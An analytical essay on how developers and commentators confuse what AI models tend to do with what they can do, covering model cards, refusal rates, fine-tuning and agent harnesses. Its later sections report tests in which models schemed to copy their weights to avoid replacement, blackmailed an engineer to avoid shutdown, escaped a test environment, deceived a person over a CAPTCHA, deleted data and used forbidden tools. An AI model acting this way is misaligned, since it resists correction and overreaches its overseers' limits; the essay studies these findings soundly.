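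*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a later technical report on a family of open models, describes tests of both the versions planned for release and "abliterated" versions, from which the developers had removed refusals. Swiss government laboratories and a security company also received early access. The stated aim was to confirm that dangerous capabilities were absent, whatever the model's alignment. Removing refusals is progress because it separates unwillingness from inability, but manual tests cannot confirm an absence, and removing refusals is only half of what OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

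### How to word an honest claim

A developer can make any of the four claims honestly by stating the conditions behind it. In these example wordings, the figures are invented and the developer counts a model as an agent if it repairs at least half of a set of bugs.

- **Claim 1.** "In November 2026 we put 300 different questions about code to the released weights, once each, with our published system prompt and harness. No question requested a change, and the model changed no files. At 95% confidence, its rate of unrequested changes under these conditions is below 1%. This does not apply to fine-tuned copies."
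- **Claim 2.** "In the same month, with the same prompt and harness, we asked the model to repair 500 bugs. In 430 cases (86%) it gave advice and did not use a tool. We did not try prompts that tell it to persist."
- **Claim 3.** "By 30 November 2026 we had tried 40 prompts in each of three harnesses. The best combination repaired 9% of a set of bugs that we had not used to choose it. Users with better prompts or harnesses may do better."
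- **Claim 4.** "Two engineers spent six weeks and $20,000 on computing to train the model on 10,000 successful runs by a stronger model, finishing in November 2026. The best trained version repaired 24% of the same bugs in the best of the three harnesses. Better training data would probably raise this figure."

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes some of the same details for its safety card, including the date of the evaluation, the number of test items, and whether a person or a language model judged the answers. The card would also state how much additional training degrades a model's alignment, if the developer knows. OpenAI's statement that gpt-oss-120b did not reach its danger threshold "even with robust fine-tuning" gives the kind of additional training but not the amount.

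A developer that has run only default tests can accurately say, "As released, this model usually answers and stops. We have not tested whether better prompts or further training would change that."

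## Where have developers confused what a model does with what it can do?

In release documents, developers usually publish a test score and a conclusion about risk, and seldom write that a model "is not an agent". They confuse propensity with capability when the score measures what the model tends to do but the conclusion depends on what it cannot do.

### GPT-4 and autonomous replication

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and the company's tests for them. In it, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at autonomous replication, which means getting money and computing power, copying itself to other machines and continuing to run without human help. ARC Evals, now called METR, ran the replication tests.

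METR described its early method on an older version of its website. If a model tried to send an email, the researchers intercepted it, and one of them replied as the experiment's instructions required. When a model got stuck, they made simple changes to the prompt to see whether it could then succeed. This was a modest search for the model's best score with any prompt and harness (E), not a record of its default behavior.

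The result supports only the claim that the versions of GPT-4 that ARC Evals tested failed with the prompts and harness it used. ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model and did not have the version that OpenAI eventually released. OpenAI disclosed both limits in the system card and wrote that ARC Evals would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the released model reliably.

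The launch version completed three more tasks than the earlier one when ARC Evals later tested it. In *ARC Evals new report*, a post about this work, the testers concluded that a developer's fine-tuning can significantly increase the skills needed for replication, even when the fine-tuning is meant for something else.

In its own conclusion, ARC Evals thought it highly unlikely that casual users without access to fine-tuning could bring these versions of GPT-4, or Anthropic's Claude, close to autonomous replication. It also warned that its tests did not set an upper limit on a model's risk, because other people might fine-tune the model, write a better harness or build tools that help it use websites. METR said on its website that its evaluations "aren't yet robust".

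This conclusion about GPT-4 was useful because OpenAI kept the weights and decided who could fine-tune them. It would have been a poor basis for publishing the weights, since anyone could then have done the fine-tuning that ARC Evals could not.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came closer to confusing a test with the ability it measures. It defined early signs of autonomous replication as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. By that definition, a model that scores 30% because its testers prompted it badly does not show early signs of the ability. Anthropic could have avoided this by treating the 50% score as evidence of the ability instead of defining the ability by it.

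### Refusal rates for Gemma and Llama 3

Wallace and colleagues, who fine-tuned gpt-oss before its release, criticise other developers for estimating the harm from open-weight models by how often the models refuse unsafe prompts. They cite the 2024 reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. The misleading zero for gpt-oss in biology shows the problem with this method.

The criticism is sound where a developer relies on refusal rates, but both reports also address capability. Google acknowledged that it could not stop people from fine-tuning Gemma for harmful purposes, and argued that the release would add little risk because more capable open systems already existed. Meta ran "uplift" studies on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, comparing what people achieved with and without Llama 3's help. These studies do not show what the model could do after hostile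 fine-tuning.

### A dishonesty score as the criterion for loss of control

xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, used a measure of propensity to decide whether the risk of losing control of a model was acceptable. Its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025 requires a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on a test called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

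A low rate of lying on MASK would suggest that a model seldom lies under the test's conditions, but it is weak evidence that people can keep control of the model, especially if it works as an agent. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, the problem was that Claude Code deleted the only copy of a set of passwords, not that it lied. The limit is also loose, since a model that lies on 49% of the questions would pass. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the watchdog AI Lab Watch objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment".

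xAI did recognise that capability matters. It wrote that many loss-of-control scenarios assume skills such as hacking, which a system might use to copy itself across servers or prevent a shutdown. It tracked those skills as part of its work on malicious use but set no numerical limit on them. The framework's only other numerical limit also concerns a propensity: a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For cyberattacks, xAI made a capability claim, that outside testers had found its models less skilled than a human professional.

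Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a model built for agentic coding. The model's dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%, well over the limit. xAI still judged the risk of loss of control to be low, because the model was weaker than Grok 4 at "dual-use" skills, which are useful for both harmful and legitimate work, and because xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch pointed out that the limit made no exception for a model's capabilities or intended use. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that the release violated the company's own policy.

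The argument from weaker skills is better than the criterion it replaced, because a model that can't escape control is less dangerous however often it lies. xAI also had some evidence for this argument. The company removed the model's safeguards and tested it in a harness that it expected to improve the results. The model solved 22.5% of Cybench's 40 hacking challenges. This is a lower bound on the model's skill, and xAI did not describe any attempt to raise the score by training the model further on hacking.

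The argument from expected use is weaker. xAI ran its general tests on the coding model because people could also use it for ordinary chat, then discounted the MASK result because few people were likely to use it that way. It also ran MASK without a harness, although it designed the model to work in one. The 71.9% result therefore comes from a kind of use that xAI expected to be uncommon, and the company gave no MASK score for the usual kind.

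The model card also reports that 26.9% of attacks succeeded in AgentDojo, a test in which attackers try to divert a model from its task. This rate is more relevant to controlling an agent, but xAI's framework set no limit for it.

Changing a setting can also move a model across the MASK limit. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate of 47% for that model when it reasons before answering and 63% when it does not, so the same weights meet the limit only with reasoning switched on. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI judged the model low-risk for loss of control "with these mitigations".

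### What happens to the criterion when the weights are public

xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, and Elon Musk promised to do the same with Grok 3 within six months, according to Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. The framework from the same month makes no provision for open weights, and most of its safeguards work only if xAI runs the model.

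xAI's filters run on its own service, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the system prompt that tells the model not to deceive users. A MASK score measured with that prompt would therefore describe only unmodified copies run with the same prompt. A limit on capability, checked by fine-tuning, would also be informative about modified copies.

xAI (2025) repeated the MASK threshold unchanged in a revised framework in December, four months after releasing a model that had exceeded it. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company still assessed loss of control by measuring behaviour, and reported its tests of dangerous capabilities separately.

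The framework that xAI (2026) issued on 30 June 2026 no longer includes the threshold. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. xAI assesses this risk through behavioural tests, simulated deployments in sandboxes (closed test environments) and monitoring after release. Simulated deployments can show what an agent does with tools, so they test this risk more directly than questions about honesty do.

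xAI no longer names a benchmark or a limit for loss of control. Outsiders could see that Grok Code Fast 1 failed the old criterion, but they cannot check a model against the new one. xAI says its mitigations take account of how it distributes a model, but it doesn't explain what it would change for open weights.

### Open-weight releases in late 2026

Developers now advertise their open-weight models as agents, so people are less likely to mistake the models for passive tools. But a developer can still present a model's tendency to refuse as a limit on the harm it could do.

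Mistral, a French developer, released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. It reported 61.7% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks. When it published the weights later that month, it reported 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company's vice president of science attributed the gains to three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

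If training caused the whole increase, the preview's score was at least 13 points below what its weights could reach with this much more training. Mistral saw "no signs of saturation", and it offers its customers the training environment it used, so some of them could continue the training. Mistral described a cluster of 3,800 GPUs, which could supply at most about 1.9 million GPU-hours in three weeks. That is nearly as much as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, though on newer hardware. Mistral probably used much less, because the same infrastructure was also running the preview.

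Some of the increase may have come from a change in the testing conditions. Mistral gave the preview a score of 49.8% on the Coding Agent Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis bases on the average of scores on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a third test. The final model scored 48%. If the index still used the same tests and harness, a 13-point rise on Terminal-Bench would mean that the other two scores had fallen by an average of about 9 points. More likely, something changed between the private tests of the preview and the public ones, and that change may also have affected the Terminal-Bench score.

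Mistral reported, as evidence of safety, that the final model refused 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, up from about 95% for the preview, and wrote that "Safety has improved alongside capability." The refusal rate is evidence of how the released model responds to similar requests, but it doesn't show how much harm people could do with the weights after removing the refusals.

Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. Most of the published scores come from Amazon's own runs, with one attempt at each task. Ergo solved 65.4% of the software tasks that Amazon took from its own businesses and kept out of the training data. These results support Amazon's claim that Ergo is a capable agent, but they are only lower bounds on what users could get from it.

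Ergo solved 21.3% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, for example. A user who ran four independent attempts at each task and could reliably recognise a correct one might solve up to about 62%. If Ergo always fails the same tasks, the share would stay at 21.3%.

Mistral and Amazon also published results for their rivals' models. The table gives the models' agentic scores and how often they refused harmful cybersecurity requests. A dash means the company did not include the model in that comparison.

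| Model | DeepSWE, one attempt (Amazon) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Mistral) | Refusals (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9% | – | – |
| Ergo | 74.2% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.5% | 40% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 59.1% | 41% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 31% | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 21% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 31B | – | – | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | – | 51% |

The comparisons contain only refusal rates for Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and these don't measure how well either model works as an agent. The agentic scores for the newest Kimi and DeepSeek models show that both can complete long tasks, but not how much they would improve with further training.

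Refusal rates are also a poor measure of whether a model acts without being asked. Kimi K3 refused 94% of the harmful requests, but in Lim and Neo's tests it was the model most likely to treat questions as instructions.

The choice of test also affects how capable a model appears. Mistral Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Amazon reports that it scored 3.1% on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1. Someone who saw only the lower score might doubt that it was an agent.

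### Zeros that measure refusal

Mistral distinguished refusal from inability when it described its competitors. In one of its cybersecurity tests, a model must reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then fix it. Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero. Mistral explained that they had refused the task.

Given that explanation, the test shows that Mistral's model is more useful for this task to people who use each model as its developer provides it, but not that it is more skilled. Mistral nevertheless reported its score as "the highest of any model" and used it to support its claim to have one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity. A fair comparison of skill would use a version of each model that does not refuse.

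In August 2026, xAI, which now publishes its model cards under the name SpaceXAI, compared Grok 4.6 with rival models in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The company says it ran its cybersecurity capability tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, because these would "mask the model's full capability". For the test CyberGym, it used rival developers' published scores without safeguards where they were available. Grok 4.6 scored 79.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 78.1%.

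SpaceXAI measured refusals in a separate test, with the normal safeguards on. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of dual-use or harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. Together, the tests measure how skilled the unrestricted model is and how often the product helps with such requests. The company also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version, and their findings supported the company's results.

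Refusals can lower scores in tests that have nothing to do with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused two of the 29 AI development tasks in SpaceXAI's test, and the company left those out when calculating the model's score of 52.1%. Counting them as failures would have lowered the score to about 48.5%, which is a worse measure of skill but better reflects what a user would get.

SpaceXAI now lists dishonesty under "Behaviors", alongside sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes. Grok 4.6 scored 1.9% on a corrected version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-playing as lying. This figure can't be compared directly with Grok Code Fast 1's 71.9%, because the old scoring may have counted many answers as lies that the new scoring would not.

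The unrestricted tests still don't estimate what Grok 4.6 could do after further training, which would matter if the company published the weights, as it did with Grok 2.5.

In the system card for o3-mini, a reasoning model released in January 2025, OpenAI advised readers to treat its capability test results as a lower bound, because more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or a different harness would probably bring out more capability. This warning applies to all scores, but it matters most when a developer uses a low score to argue that a release is safe.

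### Developers' reasons for limited testing

Developers give several reasons for not testing more. xAI wrote in 2025 that loss-of-control scenarios are speculative and hard to specify, and that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Both problems make propensity hard to measure, but they matter less for capability, because a tester can set a hacking challenge without knowing why a model might one day hack something. xAI itself says that many of the scenarios depend on skills like hacking.

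Cost and access also limit testing. The ARC Evals team wanted cheaper evaluations that it could run more often, and it could not fine-tune GPT-4 because only OpenAI had the weights. Developers of open-weight models have less excuse, since they can fine-tune their own models before release and let outside testers do the same. Before publishing the weights of Large 4, Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with reduced moderation, which helps testers tell whether the model lacks a skill or is refusing to use it.

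Developers may also expect extra testing to reveal little, as OpenAI did when it chose not to fine-tune gpt-oss on software or research tasks.

Some developers also argue that the benefits of a model can justify its risks. xAI's 2025 framework allows that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. Mistral argues that companies need models that will help them find weaknesses in their own systems. Nolan gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI models breached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

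That is a good argument for publishing a model that refuses less, and a developer can make it while admitting that the model could do serious harm.

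## Where have commentators confused what a model does with what it can do?

Commentators, like developers, confuse what a model does with what it can do. Some see a chat model answer and stop, and infer that it could not act as an agent. Others read that a model deceived someone or got out of its environment during a test, and infer that models tend to do such things.

### "AI doesn't want"

Marc Andreessen co-founded a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he described AI as a computer program like any other, which takes input and generates output. He wrote that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" and called the idea that it might decide to kill people "a profound category error". He reasoned that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas people build AI out of mathematics and code.

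The claim that a model "doesn't have goals" could mean that it has no wants of its own, or that it cannot pursue a goal somebody gives it. If a chat model answers and then waits, that is some evidence for the first meaning but almost none for the second. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call a chess program goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, meaning only that it favours one outcome over another. Such a program can beat a person without wanting anything in the human sense.

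Andreessen's essay does not say that a model can't act as an agent, and he agreed that AI will make it "easier for criminals, terrorists, and hostile governments to do bad things". But he mostly described AI as a tutor, assistant or adviser to a person who does the acting. If a criminal can put a model in a harness and give it a goal, it matters little whether the model has goals of its own.

Another common argument is that AI only responds to prompts. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, wrote that Andreessen sees AI as a technical development that "responds to prompts" (Shin's wording, not Andreessen's). Agents respond to prompts just as chat models do, because a harness sends the model a new prompt after every action.

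In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen came closer to inferring that models can't do harm from the fact that they don't. When the interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked what testable hypothesis supported his position, Andreessen said of existing systems, "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?" They were not, but in 2023 most people used these models through a chat window that could not run commands, so the models would have looked equally harmless whether or not they had the skills to do damage.

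Andreessen said he would change his mind if a system "wakes up one day and starts to do incredibly devious things". His examples were an AI that builds its own chip factories or hires someone to kill him. A model could be a highly competent agent for years without doing either. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, which fell far short of his examples but took considerable skill.

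In the same interview, Andreessen made the opposite mistake. He was answering people who fear an AI that pursues a simple goal and, as he put it, would be incapable of moral reasoning. He said that anyone could disprove this by talking to a language model, because the models are "really good at moral reasoning". That refutes the claim that they can't reason about morality, but it doesn't show that they will act on their reasoning. In *PropensityBench*, models often used a tool that they had been told was forbidden.

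The best defence of Andreessen is that he asked for evidence and proposed a way to get it. He wanted engineers to build a system, test it, find its risks and then work out how to contain them. This is sensible for a hosted model if the tests cover better prompts and harnesses as well as ordinary use. It works less well for open weights, which a developer cannot recall when a later test reveals a problem. Andreessen wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI "whatsoever". He had separate arguments for that, including open-source AI's value to students and the difficulty of stopping its spread, but the passivity of chat models does not support it.

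Andreessen has since taken a close interest in agents. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) introduces a podcast in which he discusses coding agents and "the architectural insight behind Claude Code and the Unix shell". A shell is a program that runs typed commands. Access to one lets a sufficiently skilled model work as an agent without giving it desires.

### The first agent programs

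People were already trying to turn chat models into agents two months before Andreessen's essay. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI were early harnesses that took an objective, had a language model list the tasks involved, and then worked through them. Fortune (2023) reported in April that BabyAGI turned GPT-4, which "normally just outputs words", into a useful assistant that could take actions across the internet. It said users could have the program plan and carry out a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or create and run a content marketing business.

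The technology site Tom's Hardware tried both programs over a couple of weeks and could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". The two accounts are consistent if the harness raised the share of tasks that the model attempted (t) but not the share of attempts that succeeded (c). GPT-4 no longer stopped after one answer, but it still made too many mistakes to finish long jobs. Fortune wrongly took the fact that the programs kept acting as evidence that they could do the work.

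The review did not make the opposite mistake of treating the programs' failure as proof that language models could not become agents. Its verdict applied to "right now", and it said of the promised assistant that "maybe it will be someday". It was based on only two weeks with two new programs, so their failure should barely have lowered anyone's estimate of what GPT-4 could do.

The failure was even weaker evidence about later models or further training, which turned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from a very poor agent into a competent one.

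Someone who dismissed agent programs in April 2023 was still giving good advice to anyone thinking of relying on one that month.

### Tests that put a model under pressure

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the reverse error when it argues from two dramatic results that language models "are already taking initiative". In one, OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. In the other, a different OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The page compares this to a screwdriver that is "able to think up and execute a plan" for leaving its toolbox.

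"Taking initiative" describes a tendency, while "able to" describes a capability. The CAPTCHA episode comes from ARC Evals' replication tests of GPT-4, in which researchers changed the prompt when the model got stuck. The o1 episode happened during a hacking challenge. In both episodes, the model found a surprising way to do a task testers had given it, which is evidence against the claim that models cannot act as agents. Neither episode shows that models start tasks nobody set, or how often they overstep in ordinary work.

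The page's argument is stronger as an answer to the question in its title. No screwdriver can make a plan, so a single case of a model making one is enough to show that the comparison fails. The page also predicts that models will get "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. Reinforcement learning did make some models more persistent at assigned tasks, but it reduced persistence in one of Raoof and colleagues' experiments.

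Even careful researchers can confuse capability with propensity. Bengio and colleagues write in their abstract that experiments have demonstrated "the possibility" of AI agents engaging in deception, which is a claim about capability. Their summary then refers to "the deceptive tendencies of modern frontier AIs", which is a claim about propensity, and cites a 2024 Apollo Research study whose title describes models only as "capable" of scheming.

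Apollo Research gave models a goal, in many cases with an instruction to pursue it above all else, and then let them discover an obstacle, such as a plan to replace them. Some models tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. Apollo also saw scheming under weaker instructions, though less often, so the study is some evidence of a tendency to scheme. But the rate of scheming with the stronger instruction is a poor estimate of the rate without it.

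Anthropic's blackmail test of Claude Opus 4, reported in May 2025, raises the same problem. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails suggesting that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement. It reported that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

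The 84% measures propensity, but only under those conditions. Reading it as "Claude usually blackmails people" ignores them. Tests with more ordinary conditions give much lower rates of bad behaviour. In *Instrumental Choices*, for example, models took a forbidden shortcut in 5.1% of runs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the tests involved different models and acts of very different seriousness.

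Extreme tests are still worth running and reporting. If, hypothetically, one session in 100,000 put a model in such a situation, and the model resorted to blackmail 84% of the time, a million sessions would produce about eight cases. Nobody can forecast the actual number from the 84% rate without an estimate of how often such situations arise.

Readers can make a similar mistake with scores on agent benchmarks. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) objects that these benchmarks measure reasoning, choice of tools and task completion, and so conflate intelligence with agency. A model with a high score is good at finishing the tasks it receives, but it may be no more inclined than a weaker model to go beyond them.

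### What Karnofsky meant by a tool

The idea of deliberately building AI that does not act is older than chat models. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that a highly capable AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who decides whether to take it.

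Karnofsky illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can usually separate the two steps and so choose which version of the second to use. He gave IBM's Watson playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an example of existing software with an "agent mode".

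"Tool" in this proposal therefore describes what the surrounding program does with the answer. For a language model, that program is the harness. A tool can be trained, and it must be as good as the agent at finding the best action, because both start with that step. Claude Code is close to a tool when it asks the user to approve each action, and becomes an agent when the user lets it act without asking.

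Karnofsky and Andreessen both called it a category error to say that such a program "wants" something, but Karnofsky said this only of software running in tool mode, while Andreessen said it of AI in general. Karnofsky's claim is safer because it is conditional. The proposal is still weak once other people have the weights, because they can change the second step, and so break the condition, without any retraining.

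In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute renamed the proposed systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", which makes explicit that they plan. A system that can work out the best action for any goal has most of what an agent needs, even if it only displays the result.

### Why tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen makes a different objection, arguing that tools will lose out to agents. Agents are more useful because people want to arrive more than they want good advice about a route. They are also faster, because a person who must approve every step slows the system down. If a human accounts for half of the time a trading system takes to make each decision, making the rest of the system infinitely fast only doubles its speed. In general, the speedup is at most 1/h, where h is the human's share of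 the time.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and when to consult an outside source. An agent can also decline to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, just as a model's best score can't be lower than its default score. Gwern notes that the argument assumes an agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

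The first argument has held up well, since even developers of open-weight models now advertise them as agents. The second is harder to judge. Language models get most of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, and the training that makes them good agents comes afterwards. Reinforcement learning alone made Qwen3-8B worse at repairing software.

Gwern's essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" is mainly about what people will choose to build and use. Reading "want" literally would turn a forecast about developers into a claim about how a finished tool tends to behave. Gwern does think that a sufficiently intelligent tool might develop dangerous plans within its own internal searches, and says that this seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 showed how well a model trained only to predict text could imitate agents. That is evidence of latent capability, and it means that a model trained only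 to predict text may still be able to act as an agent.

Gwern argues that somebody will retrain models to be agents, because some people will choose agents even if most are content with tools.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues accept much of this and try to design a system that stays non-agentic for as long as its operators want it to. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very few affordances and no goals. It would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer.

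Several features are meant to prevent goals from emerging. The training objective would not depend on the real-world effects of the system's answers. Each question would start from a blank state, so the system could not carry a plan from one query to the next. Training would also favour simple theories. Each extra bit of description would halve a theory's prior probability, so ten bits of hidden agentic instructions would divide it by 1,024. The paper argues that such instructions would also worsen the theory's predictions, but says the question needs more research.

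This argument concerns what training produces by itself, and the paper states that people could still make the system an agent. A user could ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and include the results in the next question. This loop is a harness and requires no retraining. "Non-agentic" here describes how the developers train and use the system, which may still be highly capable when someone else uses it differently.

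Later work on Scientist AI makes the same distinction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. It adds that its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". *AI Safety* (2026) describes such a system, in which an agent might propose installing a software patch and the predictor estimates the likely consequences.

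Fine-tuning can also make a model an agent. Bengio and colleagues note that a language model trained only to model text is not goal-directed, and that developers typically make it so through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Someone with the weights of a Scientist AI could presumably try to make it an agent in the same way.

To prevent misuse, the paper proposes security measures, laws and a second copy of the system that blocks dangerous questions and answers. That copy protects a hosted system, but anyone who downloads the weights could run the system without it. Scientist AI is therefore a proposal for a safer service, and publishing its weights would need a separate safety argument.

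### When ordinary use is what matters

Most people never write a harness or train a model. For someone who wondered in 2023 whether a chatbot would start plotting against them overnight, Andreessen's answer was reasonable, and better than a list of alarming experiments. Commentators writing for such readers can fairly describe how a model ordinarily behaves and leave out what a well-funded team could do with the same weights.

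But Andreessen was also writing for policymakers. He told Stratechery that he felt compelled to speak because "the hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", and his essay set out what governments should do about AI. Lawmakers deciding whether to restrict open weights need more than a description of ordinary use.
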